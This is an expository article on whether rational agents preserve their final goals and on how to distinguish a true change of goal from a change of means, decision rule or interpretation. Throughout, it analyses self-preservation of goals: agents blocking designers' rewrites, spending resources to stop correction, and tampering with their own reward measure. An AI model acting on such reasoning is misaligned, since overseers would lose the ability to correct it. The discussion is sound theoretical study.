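# Telling a real change of final goal from a change of means, decision rule or interpretation

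## Why an agent would keep its final goals, and the exceptions claimed

Goal preservation is the claimed tendency of rational agents to keep their final goals unchanged. The claim comes mostly from writing about artificial intelligence, where it matters whether a capable machine would change its final goals or let others change them. But the reasoning applies to any agent that chooses actions for their expected results and can foresee the effects of changing its own goals. The writers who did most to spread the claim also listed what they saw as exceptions, though it is often unclear whether those cases involve a change of final goal.

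An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake. A subgoal is something the agent pursues only because it expects this to serve a final goal. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in existence might have subgoals of buying steel wire, renting a warehouse and keeping its presses oiled. If the wire stopped helping, the machine would stop buying it.

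The usual model of a final goal is a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the machine, U could be the number of paperclips ever made. When an action might lead to any of several outcomes, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results. The total is the action's expected utility. In this model, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

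### The argument

Suppose someone offers to change the paperclip machine's final goal from paperclips to staples. The machine has to treat accepting like any other possible action, so it first forecasts the results. If it declines, its factory will make a million paperclips. If it accepts, its successor will retool the factory, and the world will get a million staples plus the two thousand paperclips already in the warehouse.

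Next the machine needs a standard for comparing these futures. Its successor would rate the staples highly, but does not exist yet and has no part in the choice. The machine's only standard at that moment is its present goal, by which accepting the offer scores two thousand and declining scores a million, so it declines.

An agent with almost any goal about the future will expect a successor with a different goal to serve the present one worse, so it has a reason to block the change. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this "goal-content integrity" and thought it in a sense more fundamental than the reason to survive, since software can copy itself or switch bodies without losing anything it cares about, as long as its goal carries on. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions.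 A new goal can even work against the old one. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to want to burn books.

Bostrom limited the argument to final goals. An intelligent agent will change its subgoals all the time as it learns more, because doing so, like keeping its final goal, gets it more of what it wants.

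The argument is also vulnerable because it assumes that a successor with a different goal will serve the present goal worse. This prediction about consequences is usually right, and the claimed exceptions are cases where someone thinks it is wrong.

### Two ways to judge the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which utility function to have from the next step on. It can choose to keep its current one. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

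Write hₖ for everything that has happened up to step k, and uₖ for the function the agent holds at step k. One way to build the agent is to have it maximise the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …

so that each stretch of the future gets its score from whatever function the agent will hold by then. Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic. Their realistic agent maximises the expected value of

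u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …

with its present function throughout, and it correctly predicts that a rewritten version of itself would act on the rewritten goal.

A hedonistic agent does best by installing a utility function that always returns 1. Every term in the sum is then at its maximum, so the total is 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value. The paper's example is a chess program that earns reward for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility function to the constant 1 by typing a command in place of a move. A hedonistic program types the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because it works out that its future self would be satisfied with any position on the board and so would win fewer games.

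An agent that judges outcomes by its present utility function, u₁, may still fail to preserve it. If the agent predicts its future as if a rewrite would not change how it later acts, it is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent ignorant.

They prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally by u₁, every later version of it will also choose optimally by u₁, at least along the course of events that actually unfolds. An earlier proof by Hibbard established only that some optimal way of acting leaves the agent unmodified. The newer theorem covers every optimal way of acting, including those that settle ties arbitrarily. It protects only the function, so the chess program might still tamper with the board software that feeds the function its rewards. This protection is a drawback if the designers got u₁ wrong, because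 the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

Some of this is close to true by definition, as Everitt and colleagues concede about the realistic agent's good performance. The formal version makes the conditions clearer. The agent must foresee what a rewrite does and judge the result by its current goal. A third condition, which is easier to miss, is that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about the world may depend on the rewrites themselves. So U has no term for what the agent values, and the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

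### How strong the tendency is

The theorem describes agents of a certain design. The philosopher Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines an agent, Sia, and draws her desires at random. Roughly, this means we have no reason to expect her to like one possible world more than another, and we can't use how much she likes some worlds to predict how much she likes the rest.

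An agent with random desires is equally likely to choose either act in a single choice between two. The bias appears when another choice follows. Suppose Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then picks one of two prizes, A or B. The change would make her prefer B.

If Sia cares only about prizes, keeping her present desires is never worse than changing them, and half the time it is better. If they favour B, she will get B either way, so she is indifferent to the change. If they favour A, she gets A only by keeping them.

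Now let her also care whether her desires have changed. Changing them leads to one outcome for certain, which is B with altered desires. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, A with her old desires or B with her old desires. The better of two random draws tends to beat a single draw, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. (If all three values come independently from the same continuous distribution, the figure is two in three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best.)

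The second version is weaker than the first because of what Sia's desires can be about. If she cares only about prizes, none of her possible desires favours the change, but if her desires can be partly about her own desires, a sizeable minority favour it. Everitt and colleagues had ruled out such desires by assumption.

Gallow has no way to assign probabilities across all the decisions an agent might face, so he claims the bias for a great many decisions, but not for all. He also describes a case in which an agent should let its goal change. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing left makes her want only to press right, and pressing right makes her want only to press left. She does best to press left and lose the desire until she next presses right, because keeping it would mean never pressing left.

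Another of his results shows how easy such cases are to construct. If we describe outcomes finely enough to include which act the agent chose, then for every available act there are infinitely many possible desires that make it the single best one. Rewriting one's own goal is also an act, so for any available rewrite there is some possible goal that makes it the best choice. Showing that such a goal exists therefore settles very little. It is more useful to ask whether replacing an ordinary goal, such as the machine's desire for paperclips, is ever the best choice by that goal's own standard.

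### The lists

Omohundro named three exceptions in his talk. He traced all of them to the fact that a system's utility function is physical. It is stored somewhere, it takes up space, and others may be able to read it.

The first exception is a utility function that refers to itself. His example is a system whose utility is the total future time during which the function stored inside it has the value zero. Such a system does best by overwriting that function. He called this case very obscure and doubted anyone would want to build such a system.

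If the function takes up a lot of memory, the system might also gain by deleting the parts it never expects to use. He thought this unlikely too.

The case that interested him most, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves conflict between agents. A system can change its utility function to value retaliating against anyone who harms it, even to its own detriment, and then show the new function to its rivals. Rivals who see the change have a reason to leave it alone. A later paper, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes a related case in which criminal systems might agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment.

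Bostrom's list has four entries, and he presents them as factors that can lead an agent to change its final goals intentionally.

- Social signalling. Potential partners may refuse a good deal with an agent they cannot trust. The agent might therefore adopt, as a final goal, the honouring of its earlier commitments, and let others verify that it has done so.
- Social preferences. Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may have reason to change them, whether to please those others or to frustrate them.
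- Preferences concerning own goal content. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Storage costs. Some part of a utility function may cost more to store or process than the chance of its ever mattering justifies, and the agent may delete it.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists of exceptions both include the resources needed to store a goal, and Omohundro's self-referring utility function is an unusual example of Bostrom's category of preferences about one's own goal content. In both Omohundro's example of threatened retaliation and Bostrom's example of honoured commitments, an agent adopts a value so that others who see it will expect behaviour they otherwise wouldn't.

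None of the entries contradicts the theorem, because each falls outside its conditions. With signals, threats and social preferences, the world responds to the goal itself. If an agent has preferences about the content of its goals, U depends on the agent's own values. The storage case falls outside because the model assumes that holding a utility function uses no resources, however long the function is.

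Bostrom also gives the example of someone deciding to have a child, who may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although at present they do not particularly value their future child or even like children. He thinks such people willingly change their values, not just their beliefs about what they value. He suggests that they may already want to be a person who cares about someone in that way, or that they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which require the change in values. He adds that human goals can be inconsistent, and that some people may want to change a few of them to reduce the conflict.

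Bostrom's footnotes give two more possible exceptions. The first concerns an agent's ontology, the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. An agent that changes its ontology might translate its representation of its goal into the new terms. The second concerns agents that follow evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Such an agent might believe that others like it exist elsewhere in the universe and that its own choices are evidence about theirs. It might then adopt a final goal that is altruistic towards them, since this would be evidence that they had done the same for it. Bostrom adds that the agent might get an equivalent result without changing its final goals, by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the altruistic ones.

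### What a claimed exception has to claim

In what follows, a claimed exception is a case in which someone holds that an agent's present final goal, U, recommends replacing U. Here, "recommends" means that the best available option that includes the replacement has higher expected utility, as measured by U, than the best available option that keeps U.

The agent's final goal must give it a reason to change that goal; indifference is not enough. Suppose the paperclip machine will shut down for good in one second and can affect nothing before then. Its goal gives it no reason to refuse a rewrite in that second, and no reason to want one. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is free to make harmless changes of this kind. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even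 if they are right, it takes a further argument to show that a goal ever gives an agent a reason to remove it. Damage and hacking also fall outside the definition, because they change the goal without the agent having any reason to change it.

A case can meet this standard as its author describes it, even though the author is wrong about what changes. Four other kinds of change look much like a change of final goal, and the paperclip machine could undergo any of them.

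A machine might stop buying wire and open a steel mill. Someone who saw only the mill could report that the machine's final goal is now to make steel, but steel is only a new subgoal, and the machine would close the mill if wire became cheap again.

The paperclip-making machine might start keeping its promises to suppliers even when breaking one would yield more paperclips. This could be a new decision disposition, a standing way of choosing that can change while the machine still ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.

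The machine's designers may instead have given it the goal "whatever the factory's owner wants". This is a goal pointer, a final goal defined by reference to something the agent has yet to find out. If the machine believes the owner wants paperclips and then learns that she wants staples, it refits the presses. Designs in which an agent is uncertain what it should value and updates on evidence about it are called value learning. From outside, such an agent can seem to replace one goal with another whenever it learns something.

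Finally, a machine built to count paperclips might come to describe the world in terms of particles and fields, without the concept "paperclip". To keep pursuing its goal, it needs a mapping that lets a goal stated in the old ontology rank the states of the new one. The machine may then have the same final goal even if every line of the code that holds it has changed.

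## What counts as the same final goal

We can find out what kind of change an agent has undergone by comparing four parts of it before and after the change. Its final goal ranks outcomes. Its beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to those outcomes for each available act. Its decision rule determines which act it chooses, given its goal and beliefs. Its interpretation of the goal's terms determines which states of the world count as containing, say, a paperclip.

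Here is the paperclip machine before any change, after it opens its steel mill, and after a rewrite that makes it want staples.

| | Before | With the steel mill | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | More paperclips | More paperclips | More staples |
| Beliefs | Buying wire is cheapest | Making steel is cheapest | Buying wire is cheapest |
| Decision rule | Maximize expected utility | Maximize expected utility | Maximize expected utility |
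| Interpretation | Ordinary meanings | Ordinary meanings | Ordinary meanings |

An agent's final goal has changed if it would still rank some outcomes differently from before once its old beliefs, decision rule and interpretation were restored. The machine with the steel mill would close the mill if it got back its old belief about the price of wire, so only its means changed. The rewrite left the machine's beliefs, decision rule and interpretation as they were, but the machine now ranks a million staples above a million paperclips, so its final goal has changed.

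The test only works if "outcome" means a complete course of events. "The factory owns a steel mill" describes part of one, so how highly the machine ranks it depends on how many paperclips it expects to follow. "The factory owns a steel mill and makes a million paperclips" keeps the same rank whatever the machine believes, provided the description includes everything the machine cares about.

The comparison also has to cover outcomes that never occur, because every choice depends on outcomes the agent rejects. When the machine turned down the offer to want staples, it compared two futures, and only one of them came about. If we compared only the outcomes that occur, the test would not detect a change to half of the machine's goal, as long as that half concerned only outcomes that never occurred.

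Decision theorists distinguish changes of preference in a similar way. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three models. In the first, preferences change only because the agent gets new information. In the second, its prior beliefs can change too. The third is more general and also lets its fundamental desires change. Prior beliefs govern how an agent interprets evidence, so restoring its old beliefs means restoring its old way of responding to evidence as well as its old information.

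### Differences that do not matter

Two utility functions can assign different numbers to the same outcomes and still represent the same goal. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, multiplies every option's expected utility by a and then adds b, so the best option stays the best. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day is warmer.

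For example, the machine might have to choose between 400,000 paperclips for certain and a coin toss that yields either a million or none. If its utility is the number of paperclips, n, the toss is worth 500,000 and the machine takes it. If its utility is 2n + 100, the two options are worth 800,100 and 1,000,100, and it still takes the toss. The multiplier a must be positive, because a negative a would reverse the ranking and an a of zero would make the machine indifferent between all options.

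Replacing n with √n keeps certain outcomes in the same order, since more paperclips still beat fewer, but it changes how the machine ranks gambles. The certain 400,000 is now worth about 632 and the toss is worth 500, so the machine refuses the toss. The goal should therefore rank gambles as well as certain outcomes. If the machine still maximizes expected utility, going from n to √n is a real revision of its goal. But its refusal of the toss would also fit a machine that values each paperclip as much as before and has adopted a more cautious decision rule.

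Adding a constant b can change an agent's behaviour when the agent collects its score in steps. Suppose a machine scores −1 for each day that an order is unfinished, and stops scoring once the order is done. It will hurry to finish. If we add 2 to each day's score, the machine earns +1 for every day of delay, so it delays the order for as long as it can. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their choices, points out that constant shifts like this are harmless only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. The safe way is to add b once, to the total score for a whole course of events.

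### A goal with a condition in it

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent whose behaviour can change completely while its goal stays the same. The agent wants X if a certain mathematical conjecture is false and Y if it is true.

Let X be paperclips and Y be staples, and let q be the probability the machine gives to the conjecture's being true. The expected utility of an act is then

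(1 − q) · (expected paperclips) + q · (expected staples).

Suppose the machine thinks the conjecture is as likely to be true as false, and expects mathematicians to settle it next month. It can buy a press that will make a million paperclips, a press that will make a million staples, or an adjustable press that will make 700,000 of either and can be set next month. The first two each have an expected value of 500,000, because each has a 50% chance of making the wrong thing. The adjustable press has an expected value of 700,000, so the machine buys it.

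Then someone proves the conjecture, so q rises to 1 and the machine makes only staples from that day on. It still ranks more staples above fewer if the conjecture is true, and more paperclips above fewer if it is false, as it always did. If we put q back to one half, it would again keep both possibilities open. An observer who didn't know about the proof might well report that its final goal had changed.

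Miller and colleagues conclude that such an agent has no need to change its utility function when it learns the answer, except perhaps to save memory by deleting the clause it no longer needs. That deletion would be a real revision, even if the agent never acted differently, because if its old doubts returned, it would no longer care about paperclips at all.

A mathematical conjecture is an awkward condition for the test because it is true in every possible course of events or in none. Once the conjecture is proved, "the conjecture is false and the factory makes paperclips" describes something that could never have happened. To compare the agent's goal before and after the proof, we have to include every outcome the agent couldn't rule out beforehand.

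In the same paper, Miller and colleagues treat wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success, as a sign that we were wrong about its goal from the start.

### One goal with a timetable

If a goal can contain a condition about a conjecture, it can also contain one about the date. Whenever an agent seems to go from one utility function, U₁, to another, U₂, at some time t, we could then say that it had a single goal all along, namely "U₁ until t, then U₂". This objection threatens the whole distinction, because it implies that no final goal ever changes.

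Expressing a goal as a utility function does not prevent this. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay arguing that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence, treats every goal, at that level of abstraction, as equivalent to maximizing some utility function. The economist Gary Becker's thesis that fixed and universal tastes can explain behaviour in general has a similar appeal.

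But we can test the combined goal's predictions about what the agent does before t. Suppose the machine knows that at midnight its designers will rewrite it to want staples. It has 100 coils of wire. At normal speed, it can turn 60 of them into paperclips by midnight, at a thousand per coil. It can also rush the other 40 through, but the presses will jam and it will get only 500 paperclips per coil. After midnight, each remaining coil will make a thousand staples.

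A machine that simply wants paperclips will rush, because rushing gives it 80,000 paperclips, while saving the last 40 coils would give it 60,000. It also has a reason to stop the rewrite. Without the rewrite, it could use all 100 coils at normal speed and make 100,000 paperclips, so it would give up almost 20 coils to block the designers.

A machine that has always had the combined goal gets one point for each paperclip made before midnight and one for each staple made after. It saves the 40 coils, because 60,000 paperclips and 40,000 staples come to 100,000 points, compared with 80,000 for rushing. It wouldn't use any coils to stop the rewrite, because the rewrite only makes it do what it was going to do anyway.

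A defender of the redescription could reply that "U₁ until t, then U₂" means the machine acts wholly on U₁ before midnight and wholly on U₂ afterwards, rather than having a goal that leads it to save wire. But then the machine doesn't have one ranking. Before midnight it ranks a history with 80,000 paperclips and no staples above a history with 60,000 paperclips and 40,000 staples, and after midnight it ranks the two the other way round. Its final goal therefore changes at midnight, even though the change is scheduled.

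Saving wire for staples is good evidence that the machine's goal isn't just to make paperclips, but it doesn't prove that the machine has the combined goal. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent, which judges the future by whatever function it will hold by then, would save the wire too. Offering the machine a different rewrite, to a function that always returns the maximum score, would distinguish the two. The hedonistic agent would accept, but a machine with the combined goal would refuse because its goal includes making staples.

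An agent's behaviour after the change can also help show whether its final goal changed. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that has altered its utility function to win other agents' trust. The machine then spends a good deal of computing power searching for a program that its earlier self may have hidden to switch it back one day. An agent that had the combined goal all along would have no earlier self with opposed aims to guard against.

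The test of earlier conduct needs an agent that expects the change, can do something about it, and isn't acting to mislead observers. A machine that doesn't expect the rewrite will act the same way before midnight whichever goal it has. A machine that wants to look cooperative might save some wire for the designers to see, though Miller and colleagues note that acting against its own interests to fool others means giving up some of what it wants.

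Watching for longer won't make up for a lack of suitable occasions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this. Suppose two hypotheses about someone's preferences predict exactly the same records but favour different acts. Any method that uses only the records gives each answer with the same probability under both hypotheses, and the probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1. So under at least one hypothesis the method is right at most half the time, however many records it has. With the machine, we need a day when wanting paperclips and having the combined goal call for different acts, such as the day before a rewrite.

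Someone determined to redescribe the machine's behaviour could also write a goal that fits everything the machine ever does, including the rush and the attempt to stop the designers. For example, the goal could award a point for each act the machine performs. Gallow's result about finely described outcomes guarantees that such goals exist. But we can only write one once we know what the machine does, so we can't use it to predict what the machine will do next. That seems a good reason to ignore a contrived goal even though it fits the behaviour perfectly, but the reason concerns what makes an explanation useful.

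### What behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied machines that learn what people want by watching them, and showed how far this problem goes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each act is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all the person's rationality, biases and errors, so it corresponds roughly to the other three parts of the model. The person's policy, π, is what they would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π.

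Armstrong and Mindermann prove that knowing an agent's policy π perfectly does not rule out any reward function R. For any R, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

For a machine that makes paperclips, this leaves several possible explanations, some of them odd. It may want paperclips and be good at getting them. It may want as few paperclips as possible and always choose the worst act for that goal. It may want nothing and have a planner that produces the same acts whatever the goal. Or it may want only to perform, at each moment, the act it does perform.

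Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help choose between the pairs of planner and reward that fit. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward yields π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The pair with no goal and the pair whose goal is whatever the machine does both need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest. Negating both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation adds only two minus signs.

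They also argue that the sensible explanation of a person is more complicated than these. It has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates, and people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples. The results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

An appendix formalizes the redescription objection. A machine can either leave a person alone or override her, which makes her behave as if she were maximizing some other reward that the machine has picked. One explanation is that she always had a "twisted" reward, made up of her ordinary preferences if left alone and the new ones if overridden, and has been perfectly rational throughout. Another is that she has had her ordinary preferences all along and the machine has forced her to act against them. Both explanations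 fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable starting point would make the twisted reward very improbable. They call such assumptions normative, because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely, and observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational.

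None of this undermines the restoration test for an imaginary agent, because its goal is part of the description. But to find out what has changed in a real agent, we need a further assumption. The convenient assumption, that the agent's decision rule stayed the same, is suspect because whether it did is part of what we want to find out. If we assume it anyway, any change in conduct that new beliefs can't explain will look like a change of goal.

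Even a correct assumption about the decision rule is not enough to identify the reward function exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied several common kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, and found that many reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. For example, suppose each state of the world is given an arbitrary number. Each time the agent acts, its reward is adjusted by adding the number for its present state and subtracting the expected number for the next state, discounted by one step. The amount subtracted at one step is, on average, added back at the next, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the agent has no reason to act differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline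 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that, under a standard model of noisy choice, an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to adjustments of this kind.

These averages depend on how the world responds to the agent's actions, so two reward functions that agree in one factory may favor different actions in another. Watching the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments respond to actions differently enough, an inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if the data don't fully determine it. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that more environments may not help if the agent's planner is unknown.

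We can learn about an agent's preferences from its mistakes if we know what kind of mistakes it makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If we know only that its average losses from bad choices will shrink to zero, we can infer its favourite act in each state from its behaviour, but nothing general about how it ranks the other acts. If we can also assume that it picks worse acts less often, according to a known formula, we can use the frequency of each mistake to infer how bad the agent thinks it is, and estimate the whole reward function within a known margin.

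The formula may be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how far an agent can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They don't expect any model of human behaviour to be free of error. The error may also go unnoticed, because inference from the wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025). Beliefs are hard to recover too, because behaviour only partly determines the agent's model of the world (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025).

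*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to watch the agent at tasks where we already know the reward. We can learn from these how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, then use that to infer the reward from its behaviour when we don't know it. If an agent handles the known tasks the same way before and after a suspected change of goal, that is some evidence that its decision rule hasn't changed.

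We can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand that only one unlikely holding can beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will probably win because of the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think she will probably lose because he is so confident. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same act. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

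This would settle the matter only if we knew what the parts of the algorithm stood for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain has no labels. So we can separate the goal from the decision rule by reading the algorithm only if we also know the fourth part, the interpretation.

### Agents with no separate goal

The four-part model assumes that an agent has a goal we can separate from the other parts and compare. Some agents fit this assumption only loosely. A person may care about both money and free time without having a settled way of trading one against the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that if we force a rational agent like this to choose between options it can't compare, it will look like an agent that has one goal and makes random errors. The apparent error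 rate varies between pairs of options, depending on how the two utilities score them.

The restoration test still works here with a small adjustment. We compare the person's earlier and later rankings, allowing each to leave some pairs of outcomes unordered. If the person used to have no preference between a pay rise and a shorter week, and now prefers the pay rise even with everything else restored, the final goal has changed.

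The model fits less well if an agent's choices depend on how we present the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had several language models answer economic questions with a single token (the unit of text they produce) and used the score they gave each answer as a measure of utility. The language models were coherent about the economic content of the options, but their choices could also shift with economically irrelevant features of the menu. For such an agent, we might find a stable ranking by holding the presentation fixed or averaging over many presentations. The test can then compare those rankings, and a change of final goal will be as well defined as the rankings are.

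Other agents may have nothing equivalent to a utility function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that human behaviour in general can be explained without a built-in utility maximizer. On this theory, people complete patterns they have learned from their society, and acting like a rational maximizer is one of the norms they have learned. The paper claims that this theory explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann's results are a reason not to settle the question by simplicity.

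If an agent is like that, the strange explanation that it wants nothing and just carries out its policy is close to the truth. We can still describe how its behaviour changes, and the change may matter a great deal to everyone around it. But a claimed exception requires a present final goal that gives the agent reason to replace it, and this agent has no such goal.

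## Testing for a change of means

When an agent with a final goal starts pursuing something new, it may only have found a better means to that goal. Miller and colleagues give the example of capturing the opponent's queen in chess, which players want to do because it makes checkmate more likely. A player who sees a checkmate that leaves the queen on the board will stop trying to capture it, but her final goal is still checkmate. Outside chess, a change of means is harder to recognize because we often don't know what would count as achieving the agent's final goal.

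### How a subgoal gets its value

The value of a subgoal is the expected utility of pursuing it. For a subgoal s,

value of s = Σ P(o | s) · U(o)

where P(o | s) is the probability of outcome o if the agent pursues s. The agent's beliefs enter only through P and its final goal enters only through U, so the value of a subgoal can change while U stays exactly as it was.

Suppose a farmer wants as much water as she can get today, and each litre is worth one point to her. She has time to walk to only one of two wells. Well A gives 10 litres with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Well B gives 15 litres with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing.

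- Well A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- Well B is worth 0.4 × 15 = 6.

She walks to A. Then a neighbour tells her that A has been failing, and she lowers its probability to 0.3. A's expected utility is now 3 and B's is still 6, so she walks to B. Her utility function hasn't changed, since 10 litres are still worth 10 points and 15 litres are still worth 15.

The farmer could also switch to well B because what she wants has changed. Suppose A is as reliable as ever, but she has taken up bathing, which needs 15 litres, and now values that amount at 25 points. B is then worth 10 points to her and A is worth 8. An observer would see the same switch in both cases. But if we apply the restoration test by giving her back her old beliefs, she returns to A in the first case and still goes to B in the second.

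News can also change a subgoal's value without changing what the agent does. A is worth more than B as long as A's probability is above 0.6. If the neighbour's report had lowered that probability only to 0.7, A would have been worth 7, and the farmer would have kept walking there.

People often say what they prefer without saying what they want it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Economists have tried to remove this ambiguity by describing what households make with the goods they buy.

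### Explaining changes of taste away

Stigler and Becker (1977) turned this approach into a general thesis about human behaviour in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, where they proposed that economists can treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They look for a change in prices or incomes to explain a change in someone's behaviour, and they count skill and knowledge among the things that affect prices.

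In their model, a household gets utility only from what they call commodities, such as the appreciation of music, which it produces by combining purchases with time, skill and knowledge. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit.

Stigler and Becker apply this to the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener's tastes. Stigler and Becker argue that listening builds skill, and that a skilled listener gets more out of each hour. If an hour of music gives a listener 2 units of appreciation at age twenty and 5 at forty, the time she needs for each unit has fallen from 30 minutes to 12. She therefore consumes more appreciation, though she may not spend more hours listening.

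With heroin, experience has the opposite effect. The commodity is euphoria, and past use makes it more expensive to produce. Suppose a dose at first gives 10 units of euphoria and later gives only 5. If the user cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8, she now needs 1.6 doses instead of one. She uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, but her desire for euphoria hasn't changed. This explanation requires her demand for euphoria to be inelastic, meaning that a large rise in its price only slightly reduces how much she consumes. Stigler and Becker infer that taxing a harmfully addictive good will do little to reduce addicts' use of it.

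They treat advertising as a change in what consumers believe. If a coat costs p and the buyer thinks it will give her g units of prestige, she pays p/g for each unit. An advertisement that doubles g halves the price of prestige to her, whether or not the advertisement is true. In terms of the wells, the advertisement has changed P but not U.

Richard Bradley's reply, in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, makes room for both kinds of change. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, set out the formula for generalised conditioning, the most general of Bradley's three models. It gives the new desirability of a prospect s as

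W(s) = Σ [V(s | αᵢ) + W(αᵢ)] · Q(αᵢ | s)

The αᵢ are the ways things might turn out. V(s | αᵢ) is how much s itself adds to αᵢ according to the agent's old desires, W(αᵢ) is the new desirability of αᵢ, and Q(αᵢ | s) is the new probability of αᵢ given s. If the farmer doesn't care about the walk itself, V(s | αᵢ) is zero and the formula reduces to the one for the value of a subgoal. The neighbour's warning changes Q, and taking up bathing changes W.

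Bradley also objected that if we keep tastes fixed, the changes of belief we have to suppose instead may be as ad hoc as changes of taste, and no better supported by evidence. This seems right in the heroin case, because we infer the user's falling capacity for euphoria from the same drug use it is supposed to explain.

 

Strohmaier and Messerli add that heroin acts on the nervous system, where a person's preferences are stored, so it would be surprising if it changed none of her fundamental preferences. Growing up and pregnancy may also change them. Other changes of preference may involve no new information. Dietrich and List describe each option by its position on many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at any time. Someone might know for years that her flat is noisy but only start to mind after a bad month. She would then rank the flat lower without having learned anything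 new about it.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and they ask us to judge it by how useful it is. It is useful here because it prompts us to look for an explanation with fixed tastes before concluding that tastes have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli reject the thesis but still recommend looking for such explanations, because we can explain any puzzling behaviour by supposing that tastes have changed. But finding an explanation with fixed tastes doesn't show that the tastes were fixed.

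### Telling the agent that the means has failed

A more direct test is to tell the agent, credibly, that the means no longer serves the end, and see whether it drops the means. If the agent wanted the means only to achieve the end, it no longer has a reason to pursue it.

Strohmaier and Messerli give an example of why we might need such a test. One person wants to do good, and obeys God because she believes that God commands what is good. Another wants to obey God, and does good because she believes that God commands it. They may behave identically all their lives. If both became convinced that God had commanded something bad, the first would have a reason to disobey and the second would not.

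The agent has to believe the news. Suppose the neighbour says that well A has run dry, and the farmer thinks his report is true with probability c. If it is false, she still trusts her old figure of 0.8, so the probability that A gives water is 0.8 × (1 − c). This falls below 0.6 only if c is more than a quarter. If she thinks he is almost certainly lying to keep the well for himself, she will keep walking to A, even though she wants only water from it.

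She also needs something better to do. If A's probability falls to 0.3 and there is no well B, going to A is still worth 3 points and staying at home is worth none.

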